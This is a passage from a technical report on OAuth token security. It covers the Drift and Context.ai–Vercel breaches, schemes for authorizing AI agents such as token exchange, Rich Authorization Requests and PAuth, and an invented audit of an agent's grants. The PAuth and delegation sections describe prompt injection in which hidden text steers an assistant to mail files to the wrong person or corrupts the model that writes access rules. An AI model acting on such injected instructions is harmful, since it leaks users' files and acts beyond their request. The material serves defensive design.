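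| Address list for refresh tokens | Refuses refresh requests from other addresses | Stops most outside thieves from getting new access tokens |

The address list comes closest to the control that protected Okta, but it only checks requests for new tokens, so a stolen access token could still work until it expires. The supplier sets the list, so the customer has to trust that it is short and correct. Salesforce allows up to 256 addresses for each application.

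Bradbury argues that DPoP, which ties a token to a key held by the application, could have avoided the central problem. That would depend on where Drift kept the key, because the attacker was inside Drift's AWS environment and might have taken the key along with the token.

Salesforce's documentation gives 11 May 2026 as the deadline for all four requirements, but the changes arrived later. Lightico (2026), a Salesforce partner, told its customers that Salesforce had notified partners on 27 May and would enforce the rules by 25 June. Docusign (2026) was still putting them in place in August. Once a partner confirms that it has adopted the controls, Salesforce locks them so that the partner can't turn them off. An auditor should ask each supplier when it confirmed adoption.

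Salesforce is also replacing connected apps. According to its *Spring ’26 Release Architect Highlights*, it now restricts the creation of new ones in favour of the newer external client apps. Existing connected apps continue to work, so an inventory has to cover both types. Some older connected apps still sign in with a stored username and password. Salesforce's *Summer ’26 Release Architect Highlights* schedules the end of that method for the Winter '27 release, while according to Oracle's *Migrate Salesforce Adapter Resource Owner Password Credentials (ROPC) Based Connections*, existing connections will work until a release on 20 February 2027.

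## Context.ai and Vercel, 2026: one employee's consent to an AI office tool

An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, had connected a tool from the AI company Context.ai to a work Google account. In spring 2026 an attacker with a token stolen from Context.ai used that connection to get at secrets belonging to Vercel's customers. Unlike Drift's customers, who had chosen to use Drift, Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai.

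### What the two companies say

Both companies published accounts on 19 April 2026. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the tool was its AI Office Suite, launched for consumers in June 2025. The suite's agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications. In March 2026 Context.ai detected and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the product down. Context.ai learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

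Context.ai says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. Context.ai may have inferred the settings from the grant itself. That would be reasonable, because Google refuses applications that an administrator has blocked. "Allow All" means only that the employee approved every permission the tool requested. It isn't a Google scope, so it doesn't show what those permissions were.

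Vercel's bulletin (2026) mentions neither the permissions nor the company's own settings. It says the attacker used access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and then the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the values an application reads when it runs, which often include database passwords and keys to other services. The attacker read variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, a mark that stops anyone from reading the value afterwards.

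Some analysts wrote that Vercel stored the unmarked variables unencrypted. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that Vercel encrypts all of them, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*. Encryption made little difference here, because Vercel's systems decrypted the unmarked values for anyone with the right access.

### The dates, and the one that is missing

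Hudson Rock, a company that studies stolen credentials, found that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February after the employee searched for Roblox cheats. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the stolen data included Google Workspace credentials and keys to several of Context.ai's systems. The theft could explain the later break-in at Context.ai, but Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls the link unconfirmed.

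| Date | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai launches the AI Office Suite | Context.ai |
| February 2026 | Malware steals a Context.ai employee's credentials | Hudson Rock |
| March 2026 | Context.ai detects and stops the intruder | Context.ai |
| 27 March | Google removes Context.ai's Chrome extension from its store | An outside researcher |
| 10 April | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked key | The customer, on X |
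| 19 April | Vercel publishes the client ID, and both companies describe the attack | Both companies |
| 22 April | Vercel reports additional compromised accounts | Vercel |
| 16 October | Vercel finishes its remediation and closes the incident | Vercel |

The customer said the leaked key had never existed outside Vercel, which would put the exposure at least nine days before Vercel's announcement. This is one person's report, and it doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the theft by then. Vercel also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to this attack, so the key could have leaked another way.

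Neither company says when the attacker used the token. Context.ai says only that the theft happened before it shut down the AWS environment. The shutdown wouldn't have ended the grants, which Google stores, and Context.ai doesn't mention revoking any tokens in March. A thief who had copied refresh tokens and the application's secret could have kept using them from another computer.

Analysts filled in the missing dates with more confidence than the evidence allowed. On 20 April, Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) dated the compromise of Context.ai's application to June 2024 and described a 22-month attack. It marked the start as "confirmed", although the AI Office Suite didn't exist until a year later. The next day, Trend Micro moved the start to February 2026, cut the duration to about two months and apologized for overstating how many customers' secrets were exposed. The corrected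 timeline still lists the attacker's use of the token in March as confirmed by both companies, but neither company's statement gives that date.

Wiz's sample search of Gmail activity covers only 1 to 31 March, so it would miss anything the attacker read in April. It is safer for other organizations to search their logs from the start of February until the day the grant ended.

### The missing step between the token and the account

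Neither statement explains how a stolen OAuth token gave the attacker control of the employee's account. A token lets its holder call Google's APIs within certain scopes, but it doesn't sign the holder in to Google. With a token for reading mail, the attacker could download the employee's messages but couldn't use it to sign in to Vercel's website with Google.

Vercel may have meant "take over" loosely. If the token gave access to mail, the attacker could have asked another service to send the employee a sign-in link or password reset, then read it in the inbox. If it gave access to Drive, the attacker could have found a password in a file. Either way, the attacker might have gotten into the Vercel account without controlling the Google account.

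The attacker may also have had a second credential, such as a copied browser session. Cantina's *Vercel's April 2026 incident was an oAuth-to-control-plane breach* (2026) traces the attack from the Context.ai compromise to a Google "account session" and then to Vercel. A session would have let the attacker sign in to anything that accepted the employee's Google account. But Cantina doesn't explain how the attacker would have got a session from a token.

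Vercel could probably tell from its own logs whether the attacker used only the token or also had a second credential. A sign-in to the employee's Google account from an unfamiliar device would suggest a second credential. If the logs showed only calls under Context.ai's client ID, the attacker probably used only the token. Vercel closed the incident without publishing either kind of record.

#### What the reported scopes would allow

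Neither company has published the scopes. SlashID's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) acknowledges this, then infers a list from the product's features and from reporting by Help Net Security, whose account of the breach names no scopes. The table therefore shows what each scope would have made possible, not which scopes the employee approved.

| Scope | Basis for the claim | What it would allow | What it would not allow |
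|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, read only | Researchers who examined the Chrome extension | Reading every file the employee could open | Changing files or reading mail |
| drive | SlashID's inference from the product's features | Reading, editing and sharing those files | Reading mail |
| gmail.readonly | SlashID, citing press reports | Reading all mail, including reset links from other services | Sending or deleting mail |
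| calendar | SlashID, citing press reports | Reading and changing calendar entries | Reading mail or Drive files |
| admin.directory.user | SlashID, citing press reports | Managing other people's accounts, if the employee was an administrator | Managing accounts, if the employee had no such rights |

The directory scope would offer the shortest route to a takeover, because an administrator with enough rights can use it to reset passwords. But nobody has published the employee's role in Workspace, so even a confirmed list of scopes would not establish whether the grant allowed password resets.

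OX Security's *Supply Chain Attack Hits Vercel* (2026) gives a different account, in which the attack on Vercel began when the employee installed Context.ai's Chrome extension and gave it full read access to Drive. If the attacker had only that access, they probably got into Vercel using something in a file. Push Security (2026) says that the attacker also took employee records, source-code tokens and other internal data. Those claims resemble a post on a criminal forum that offered Vercel's data for $2 million. Vercel has confirmed only the theft of environment variables.

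### Searching for the published client ID

Vercel published the application's client ID because the tool had hundreds of users across many organizations. Google Workspace administrators could search their own company's OAuth log and token lists for the ID. Vercel published it about seven hours before explaining the origin of the attack, so administrators could start checking before they knew which product it belonged to.

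A match in the token list proves that an employee gave the application access, and the record shows which scopes they approved. The attacker may not have had that employee's token, since Context.ai thinks only some of its users' tokens were taken. API calls under that client ID would be evidence of theft if they were made when the employee wasn't using the tool, or from addresses that Context.ai didn't normally use. If the company's edition of Workspace doesn't log API calls, it should assume that the attacker read whatever the scopes and the employee's rights allowed.

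Finding no match for the published client ID proves less, partly because Context.ai had at least two IDs. According to The Hacker News, Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, a company that sells software for managing OAuth grants, found a second one, with read access to Drive, in the Chrome extension. OX Security says the extension contained the published ID. Blasco's version seems more likely, because Blasco first identified Context.ai through a different grant registered under the same project number. A search for the published ID could therefore miss an employee who had used only the extension.

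Both IDs begin with the same project number, 110671459871. For checking tokens, Wiz tells administrators to look for any client ID that contains this number, which would catch both. Wiz's search of the OAuth log uses the full published ID, so it would miss the other one.

The order of Wiz's steps creates another gap, because the log is searched for authorizations first and only the users found there have their tokens checked. The log is kept for six months, so on 19 April it reached back only to about 19 October 2025 and would not show someone who connected the tool in its first four months. Trend Micro is right that a two-month attack fell within the retention period, but the consent that made it possible could be much older. Checking every employee's tokens avoids this problem.

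Even the full token list may not show every past connection. Blasco reported that Google had deleted the account behind the tool. If that also removed the tool's grants from users' lists, an administrator who searched in late April for an ID that worked in March could have found nothing. The employee may also have removed the application. Cantina notes that Google's list of accessed apps can take up to 48 hours to reflect a new grant or a revocation, so the results of a search on the first day may be out of date.

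The search also covers only the company's Google accounts. Context.ai says its agents acted in users' other applications through a third company's service, which it doesn't name. If that service registered its own client IDs, a grant to read an employee's Slack messages might appear under a name unrelated to Context.ai. Wiz gives separate checks for Entra and Okta, but these detect a single sign-on connection. A match would show that employees could sign in to Context.ai with company accounts, not that they had given it access to their files.

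Administrators who start searching now will find much less. The March entries in the Admin console had expired by the time Vercel closed the incident in October, so only copies the company had exported would remain. Deleting the grant doesn't disable any keys the attacker copied.

### Why Vercel was on no customer list

Context.ai had at least one user with a Vercel work address, though it says that Vercel "is not a Context customer", which may be accurate as a description of its contracts. When Context.ai informed the customer it had identified in March, it didn't know about the stolen tokens. Even if it had, it would have had to search its user accounts for employers' email domains to find Vercel, because a list of paying companies wouldn't have included it.

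An employer also has difficulty keeping track of free sign-ups, because they produce no contract or invoice and nobody sends the supplier a security questionnaire. Suppose Ana, who works in purchasing, tried the office tool one afternoon to make a presentation. If the security team asked her department for a list of its AI suppliers, she could truthfully leave out Context.ai, but her grant would still be in Google's token list.

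Push Security finds an average of 17 AI applications connected to each organization's Microsoft and Google accounts, and guesses that most organizations have approved no more than one or two. The average presumably comes from companies that use Push's product, so it may not hold for others. Push also suspects that the Vercel grant was left over from a trial the employee had forgotten. That is plausible, but neither Vercel nor Context.ai has said when the employee granted access or last used the tool.

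### Who should decide

The employee's approval was Vercel's last chance to stop the connection before Context.ai held a token. Push argues that Vercel would have avoided the attack if it had required an administrator's approval for new applications. That is probably right, but only if the administrator had refused to approve Context.ai.

A reviewer would have had reasons to refuse. A request to read all of someone's mail goes beyond what a presentation tool needs, and drive.file would probably give it enough access to documents. But the reviewer couldn't have known what a Context.ai employee would later download, and Context.ai might well have passed a security questionnaire, as Salesloft did before the Drift thefts.

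| Policy | What it costs | Would it have stopped this grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees consent for themselves | Each employee judges suppliers alone, and mistakes also expose colleagues' files | No |
| An administrator approves each application on request | Employees wait, and reviews take staff time | Only if the administrator refused |
| Employees can connect only applications on an allowlist | Someone has to review tools in advance and keep the list current | Yes, unless the tool was on the list |

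User consent requires the least work of any policy until something goes wrong. Ana gets her presentation the same afternoon, and nobody else has to do anything. But she is also deciding whether the tool can reach every file that colleagues have shared with her. In Vercel's case, much of the harm fell on customers, who had no say in the employee's choice.

Administrator approval takes time. Nudge Security puts a manual review at 45 minutes per grant, though this may be high because the company uses the figure to advertise an AI agent that does the work. At that rate, reviewing Push's average of 17 AI applications would take just under 13 hours. If 400 employees asked for the same tool and someone reviewed each request separately, it would take 300 hours. It makes more sense to review an application once and again when it requests new scopes.

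An allowlist lets employees quickly confirm that a tool is approved. But an employee who can't connect an unlisted tool to a work account may upload the files to a private account instead, where the company has no grant to find. The list also goes out of date. If Ana's company had approved the AI Office Suite in 2025, the entry could easily have stayed on the list after Context.ai shut the product down in March.

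None of these policies protects a company if an approved supplier's tokens are later stolen, as happened to Drift's customers. A new policy also leaves existing grants in place, so someone still has to remove the ones nobody needs.

#### What people remember and understand

Leaving the decision to employees works better if they understand the request and remember to withdraw access later. Balash and colleagues tested this with Google users in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2022), three years before Context.ai's tool appeared. They surveyed 432 people, of whom 52% recalled giving access to at least one third-party application. When they checked the records of 214 of these people, 67% had at least one application connected.

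The 15-point difference suggests that asking employees which tools they have connected is a poor substitute for reading the token lists. It doesn't measure how many people forget, because the second group was smaller and had agreed to share its records.

The participants' worries are more troubling for user consent. After looking at their own connections, they worried most about applications seeing personal details such as their email address, and less about access to calendars, mail and cloud storage, which exposes far more. The researchers suggest that people may trust applications that connect to Google because they trust Google. The participants were members of the public, and employees might take more care with company files, but the Vercel employee also approved everything.

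#### When the application itself is malicious

Context.ai offered a real product and lost its users' tokens, whereas in consent phishing the attacker registers the application and tricks people into approving it. The FBI's September warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), describes such attacks since late 2025 on prominent people, their families and their acquaintances. The attackers pose on a messaging app as officials, journalists or other public figures and send a link that supposedly opens a shared file.

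The link leads to a genuine permission screen from a company such as Google or Microsoft. The victim signs in on the real login page, so checking the web address doesn't reveal the trick, and the attacker never needs the password or the second factor. If the victim presses "Allow", the attacker's application can use the permissions it requested, which may include reading and sending mail.

The FBI warns that changing the password won't end this access and that the victim has to remove the application in the account's security settings. Google's rule for mail scopes is an exception, but the advice to remove the application is right in either case.

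An allowlist would stop most of these applications on work accounts, because an attacker's newly registered client ID wouldn't be on it. But the FBI says the attackers send messages to people's personal accounts, where an employer's rules usually don't apply.

A work account's OAuth log records consent to a malicious application the same way as consent to any other, and doesn't include the message that persuaded the user. The FBI asks victims to keep screenshots of these messages, which may be the only evidence that someone tricked them into pressing "Allow".

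## Proposals for authorizations that name the agent and the task

Ana asks her assistant to "send the March report to Dana". If her company uses Google, the assistant could do this with the gmail.compose scope, and the grant would look the same if she had asked it to email the whole company. Gmail's log would show the recipient, but neither the grant nor the log would contain her request.

Several proposals would add details of the agent or the task to the authorization itself.

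| Proposal | What it would record besides a scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The agent that acts for Ana, and any agents before it | Published standard |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Dana's address and the file | Published standard |
| Delegation credentials | Ana's signed statement of which agent may act for her, and within what limits | Argued for |
| Delegation stored in the access policy | Each hand-off from Ana to an agent or between agents, with its conditions | Tested on synthetic data |
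| PAuth | Ana's signed request and the exact call it implies | Tested on mock services |

### Token exchange

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can exchange one token for another at an authorization server. In its example, a server receives a user's token and exchanges it for one that works with a backend server. An MCP server that needs Ana's mail is in a similar position.

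The program sends the authorization server a token that represents Ana and can add one that represents the agent. If it sends only Ana's, the result is impersonation, and the mail service can't tell the agent from Ana. If it sends both, the authorization server can issue a token that identifies Ana as the user and the agent as the "actor", depending on the server's policy.

Suppose Ana's assistant, Inbox Helper, passes the job of sending the report to a specialized agent called mail-sender. The contents of the token might be (with invented values):

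```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
  "aud":   "https://mail.example.com",
  "sub":   "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp":   1775037600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-sender",
    "act": { "sub": "inbox-helper" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" is the user, "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "exp" is the token's expiry time. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the "act" nested inside it identifies an earlier actor.

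Under the token exchange standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and exclude them from access decisions, so token exchange doesn't check every agent in the chain. The mail service may refuse this request because it doesn't let mail-sender act for Ana. It must not refuse the request because Inbox Helper handled the task earlier, or accept it because it trusts Inbox Helper.

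An auditor can still use the earlier actors to trace the history of the request if the mail service logs them. South recommends the actor field for this purpose because it lets a log distinguish the person who authorized an action from the agent that performed it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID already lists both in its sign-in log.

The actor field doesn't prove who holds the token. If this were an ordinary bearer token and a thief used a copy, the log would still show mail-sender. An actor field in Drift's tokens would likewise have identified Drift even while the thief was using them.

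Token exchange also complicates revocation, because the new token has no lasting link to the original. Revoking Ana's original token may leave the new one working, so an investigator has to find out which other tokens the agent obtained with the original.

### Rich Authorization Requests

A token with an actor field still has an ordinary scope, so it contains nothing about Dana or the report. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, let an application describe the access it wants in a structured parameter called authorization_details. For Ana's request, it might contain:

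```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type":        "https://mail.example.com/send-file",
    "locations":   ["https://mail.example.com/api"],
    "actions":     ["send"],
    "recipient":   "dana@example.com",
    "attachment":  "file-7731",
    "maxMessages": 1
  }
]
```

The standard supplies "type", "locations" and "actions" for any service to use. The mail service would have to define the last three fields itself. Ana could then decide on the consent screen whether the assistant may send this file to Dana once. The authorization server could put the approved details in the access token, and the mail service could refuse to send the file to anyone else.

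Lodderstedt and colleagues expect authorization servers to store the approved details with the grant, which would help an auditor. These details may differ from what the assistant requested. For example, the assistant could leave the attachment blank, Ana could pick the file on the consent screen, and the server would then add the file's ID.

An entry with several values in the standard's common fields covers every combination of them, so the details need careful writing. If an application requests "read" and "write" for "contacts" and "photos" in one entry, it can change contacts even if it only needed to read them. To keep the permissions separate, it has to use two entries.

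Nobody can use the standard for mail until a mail service defines the fields, because the authorization server must refuse types and fields it doesn't recognize. Google's token record and Microsoft's delegated grant have a field for scopes but none for these details. The standard's main example is a bank payment, where the amount and recipient are known in advance.

Reviewing many such grants would also be harder than reviewing scopes. There is no standard way to compare two sets of details, so an audit tool would need each service's own rules to work out whether one agent has more access than another.

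### Internet drafts on agents and delegation

Several internet drafts from 2026 try to fill gaps in the two published standards. An internet draft is a working document that its authors submit to the body that publishes internet standards. It has no official standing and expires after six months unless they renew it.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) deals with the list of earlier actors. RFC 8693 allows such a list but doesn't define how successive servers should preserve, extend and check it. A server could drop Inbox Helper from the sample token, and the mail service would have no standard way to detect this. The draft defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. Prasad and colleagues addressed the April version to the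 SPICE working group and the June version to the OAuth group. The June version expires on 17 December 2026.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one format for the actor field across several kinds of token, with a label for the type of actor. A mail service could use this label to tell an AI agent from a backup program. The March version also covers tying tokens to keys that the actors hold. The April version was set to expire on 1 November, so it has lapsed unless McGuinness renewed it.

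*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a June 2026 draft, would let a service that refuses a request indicate which authorization details it needs. If the mail service required permission to send one particular file, Ana's assistant could then ask her for it without guessing the format.

### Credentials that the user signs

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose a system that would give Ana's assistant three linked tokens. An ordinary ID token identifies Ana. An agent-ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its capabilities and limitations. Ana signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and specifies what the assistant may do and when that permission expires. She can also include the assistant's goal and an address where services should report its actions.

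The mail service could check Ana's signature before it sends the report. The signature would be good evidence that someone with her key approved this assistant and these limits, though she may not have read them closely.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. "Tell Dana how March went" describes a task, while "read file 7731 and send mail to dana@example.com" lists resources and operations that ordinary software can check. They recommend enforcing resource limits and using task descriptions as additional guidance, because a model can misread a description or follow a version supplied by an attacker.

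People are unlikely to write such rules by hand, so South and colleagues suggest having a model translate a plain sentence into rules, which the user then reviews. They acknowledge that users may miss subtle translation errors and that an attacker may manipulate the model that writes the rules. They argue for the design and describe possible uses, but don't report testing it.

### Delegation through several agents

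*Overlaying Governance*, by Ibrahim and Li of Huawei, proposes handling delegation in the system that already decides who may open a file. Each delegation becomes a relation in that system, with a scope and conditions such as an expiry time or a requirement to be on the company network. Each agent can pass on only part of the access it received.

In simplified form, suppose a request has passed through $n$ hand-offs. The system allows operation $o$ on item $x$ at time $t$ if

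$$(o,x) \in U(t)\ \text{ and, for every } i \le n,\ c_i(t) \text{ holds and } (o,x) \in S_i, \qquad S_n \subseteq \dots \subseteq S_1$$

where $U(t)$ is what Ana herself may do, $c_i$ is the condition on hand-off $i$, and $S_i$ is its scope.

For example, Ana might let Inbox Helper read all quarterly and monthly reports and write to any colleague until six o'clock. Inbox Helper could then let mail-sender use only the March report and write only to Dana. If Ana withdrew her permission at noon, mail-sender would fail the next check, even though nobody had withdrawn the permission Inbox Helper gave it. The check takes every hand-off into account, whereas RFC 8693 excludes earlier actors from the access decision.

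The policy system would record each hand-off in one place, but an auditor would need the system's history as well as its current state. Otherwise, an auditor investigating the next day would not see the relation Ana withdrew at noon.

Ibrahim and Li support the framework with formal proofs and measure how much time its checks add on large synthetic policies. They don't report using it in a company.

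### PAuth: permission derived from the request

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, short for Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization, in which the user's request itself is the authorization. Ana signs the text "send the March report to Dana", and the assistant's software passes it to the services involved. The mail service uses its own AI model to translate the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that determines the mail call, which the researchers call a slice. With invented tool names, it might be:

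```
let report = Drive.find("March report")
let dana   = Contacts.find("Dana")
Mail.send(dana.email, report.id)
```

The service uses the slice as a rule for checking the assistant's call, and never runs this program. The model that writes the program receives the request and descriptions of the available tools but no outside data, so an attacker can't influence it with instructions hidden in a message.

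The mail service still needs a way to check which address the contacts service returned. The contacts service puts the address in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and the call that produced it. The assistant forwards the envelope with its request to send the report. The mail service checks the signature and compares the address in the envelope with the recipient in the request. If hidden text in the report causes the assistant to write to someone else, the addresses don't match, and the mail service prompts Ana to approve or reject the message.

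#### The test

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, most of them from AgentDojo, a framework for testing attacks on agents. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition.

| Version of the tasks | Tasks completed without a question to the user | Wrong calls stopped |
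|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten with missing details | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The results were the same in AgentDojo and in OpenClaw, a separate agent program that exchanged signed envelopes with the services over a network. GPT-4.1 wrote the programs for the reported runs, and three other models also wrote correct programs for the tasks they were given.

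This is good evidence that the checking works when the request is clear, but weaker evidence that it works on people's real instructions, because the researchers rewrote the unclear tasks themselves and used mock data. "Stopped" means the service would ask the user for permission. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't measure how often a busy person would approve a wrong call.

#### Costs and assumptions

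Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the type of task, and every service that checks the task must pay for its own translation. If 2,000 employees each gave an agent 20 tasks a day and two services checked each task, the services would together spend between $160 and $3,040 a day on translation.

PAuth doesn't require anyone to trust the agent, but Ana has to review each task carefully before she submits it, and her screen must show the text she is really signing. The services' models must translate that text correctly, and each service must report its own data truthfully. The services must also prevent the agent from repeating an approved call in another session, which could send Dana the report twice. Every service that checks the request has to see its text, so Ana gives up some privacy.

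A company whose mail service doesn't yet support PAuth could still use it by installing a proxy that checks each call and then makes an ordinary OAuth request. The proxy would hold a normal token with a broad scope. Anyone who stole that token could call the mail service directly and avoid the checks.

An auditor would benefit most if the mail service kept a signed copy of Ana's request with its record of the assistant's call. The auditor could then compare what Ana asked for with what the assistant did.

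### Are scopes the wrong unit for agents?

Sharma and colleagues think narrower OAuth scopes would not solve the problem of agents getting more access than a task needs. A mail service could offer one scope for each combination of recipient and file, but a user with 2,000 colleagues and 500 reports would need a million scopes. Even then, no scope fixed in advance could cover "send the report to whoever missed Tuesday's meeting", because the agent has to look up the recipients first. They make a similar objection to Rich Authorization Requests, which need concrete values when the user gives approval.

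In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) also find that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants access. They use a similar example, an assistant that prepares a report and sends it to a chosen recipient. Permission to read the source records doesn't necessarily include permission to send them out, and a contact's details may change while the message waits in a queue.

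South defends existing OAuth for a more limited case, where one organization controls sign-in and policy for all the tools and the agent works while its user is present. That organization can then give the agent few permissions and rely on each service to enforce the user's rights. South and colleagues prefer resource limits, which supports the same approach, although they want to add new credentials.

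Narrow grants work fairly well for Ana's request. She could give the assistant drive.file, pick only the March report, and add gmail.compose. She would have to supply Dana's address, because neither scope lets the assistant search her contacts. An attacker who took control of the assistant could send the report to the wrong person, leak her drafts or send embarrassing messages in her name, but couldn't read the rest of her mailbox or Drive. A company rule against sending files to outside addresses would reduce the damage further.

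The grant still wouldn't restrict the assistant to Dana. The approach also works less well for a general assistant. If Ana asks it to "deal with my inbox", it needs to read nearly everything and reply to people she hasn't listed, so the grant can't be narrowed much.

#### Which report, and which Dana?

A permission limited to the task has to specify details that Ana's sentence omits. Her Drive may contain a draft and a final version of the March report, and the company may employ two people called Dana. If the assistant sends a link instead of an attachment, it may also have to change the file's sharing settings, which is a separate operation in Drive.

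PAuth lets the agent fill in these details by proposing a more precise version of the request, with the added values highlighted for the user to confirm. If Ana confirms the wrong Dana, every service will enforce the request as confirmed, including the mistake. A covering note could lead to another question for Ana, because PAuth treats model-written text as a value the service can't predict.

Sharma and colleagues set ambiguity aside as a separate problem, reasonably, since gmail.compose is just as broad when the request is clear. But the two problems often occur together in their results, where 29 of the 100 tasks as originally worded required asking the user a question.

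#### How many questions Ana would have to answer

Suppose Ana gives the assistant 20 tasks a day and each requires three calls. If she had to approve every call, she would answer 60 questions each day. With PAuth, she would review 20 task descriptions and, if the rate in the test held for her work, answer further questions about six of them. With a broad OAuth grant, she might answer one question on the first day and none after that.

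Ana would probably be less safe with sixty questions a day than with six, because people who see constant requests start to approve them without reading. South expects this problem to grow as people use more agents. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard South describes, sends the question to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work. That helps if Ana is travelling when the assistant needs an answer, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions.

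South and colleagues suggest a compromise in which fixed rules handle routine operations and the user approves only unusual or sensitive ones. For example, the assistant could send the March report to a colleague without asking but would need approval to send it to a supplier. The company would have to decide which operations are sensitive, and an attacker could still misuse routine operations.

#### Beyond one company

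The case for existing OAuth is much weaker if Dana works for the steel supplier and her own agent receives the report. Ana's company can't see or control what that agent does next, and the two companies may not recognize each other's agent identities. South also considers current OAuth insufficient for agents that work long after the user's request, pass tasks to other agents or serve several people at once.

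Within Ana's company, narrow grants are the better choice for now because an administrator can use them with Gmail today. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which a company can reliably trace an agent's action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let them contest it afterwards. The more precise proposals are most worth the extra effort where one wrong detail can do serious harm, as with a bank payment. The user usually knows the payment's amount and recipient in advance, and a single approval can cover both.

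## A worked audit of one agent with four grants

Before a company can narrow an agent's grants, it has to find out what people have already approved. This example uses an invented company, Tarn Valley Pumps, and invented figures. The company's 400 employees use Google Workspace, GitHub and, since it bought a smaller firm, Microsoft 365. An agent called Quote Desk answers the sales team's questions about prices. It reads price lists in Drive, technical drawings in Microsoft 365 and the price calculator's code on GitHub, then posts its answers in a chat channel.

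The audit takes place on 1 December 2026 and covers the agent's activity from 1 to 30 November. Tarn Valley built the agent itself, so the auditor can inspect its settings and credentials. If Tarn Valley had bought the agent, the supplier would hold most of them.

### Finding the agent's identities

The company's register of AI agents lists Quote Desk once, with an owner in the sales department and three identities: a client ID at Google, a service principal in Entra and a GitHub App. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, recommends regularly comparing such a register with the agents that are actually running, so the auditor looks at the server where Quote Desk runs.

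The agent's settings file, which nobody has changed since March 2025, contains a GitHub token that starts with gho_, the prefix for OAuth app tokens. Iris, an owner of the company's GitHub organization, finds the app on her page of authorized apps. It is listed as "RFQ prototype", so a search for "Quote Desk" would have missed it. The app was an early version of Quote Desk, and she had connected it to her own account for a demonstration.

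The same file contains an API key for the chat service and the password that Lena, a sales manager, uses for a steel supplier's price portal. Marek, a sales engineer, runs a second copy of the agent on his laptop, with the same settings file and access to a browser in which he is signed in to Google. Quote Desk therefore acts under seven identities, four of which are missing from the register.

### Listing the grants

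| Grant | Type of access | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| drive.readonly, from Lena and Marek | User-delegated | Reading any Drive file that Lena or Marek can open |
| Files.Read.All, application permission | Service | Reading every file in Microsoft 365 |
| GitHub App | Service | Reading the code in three private repositories |
| OAuth token with the "repo" scope, from Iris | User-delegated | Reading and changing code in 120 repositories |

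These four grants have five records, because Google keeps separate records for Lena and Marek. Iris's token is user-delegated, which usually limits an agent to what the user can open, but here the user is an organization owner, who can open everything.

### Access that leaves no grant

The chat key, the portal password and Marek's browser session do not appear in any list of OAuth grants. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards institute NIST, says people commonly leave API keys in settings files and logs, give agents their own passwords, and run agents under their own accounts on a laptop. To find such access, the auditor has to read the agent's settings, search its server for secrets and ask the people who use the agent.

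Each kind of access also leaves a different audit trail. The supplier's portal records Lena's name whether she or the agent signs in. The chat service can identify the key but can't distinguish the agent from someone who has copied the key. Google records the agent's work in Marek's browser as Marek's.

A key may also start an agent rather than give direct access to data. OpenAI's *Authenticate with Workspace Agent access tokens* describes a token that triggers one of a company's shared ChatGPT agents. Anyone who holds the token could make that agent use its connected apps, even though none of those apps has a grant for that person. Quote Desk has no such token, but the auditor should check for one.

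### Calculating effective reach

The auditor lists the Drive files that each employee can open and compares the lists by file ID, since two files can have the same title. Lena can open 12,000 files and Marek 9,000, and 7,000 files are on both lists. The agent can read

$$12{,}000 + 9{,}000 - 7{,}000 = 14{,}000$$

files. Adding the two lists without removing the overlap would give 21,000, half as many again as the real number. With ten employees it is easier to merge the lists and count the distinct IDs than to subtract every overlap.

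The overlap also determines how much access each revocation removes. Marek can open only 2,000 files that Lena can't, so deleting his grant would still leave the agent with 12,000 files, while deleting hers would leave it with 9,000.

On Microsoft 365 the agent can read all 80,000 files. That brings the total across both platforms to 94,000, counting a document twice if the company keeps a copy on each. On GitHub, Iris can open 118 private repositories and two public ones. These 120 include the GitHub App's three repositories. The App can only read those three, but Iris's token can also change them.

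Marek's browser adds no Drive files to the total, because his grant already covers the same 9,000. But the agent can use the browser to edit, share and delete those files and to read and send his mail. If someone deleted his grant and left the browser signed in, the laptop copy could still open his files and the total would stay at 14,000.

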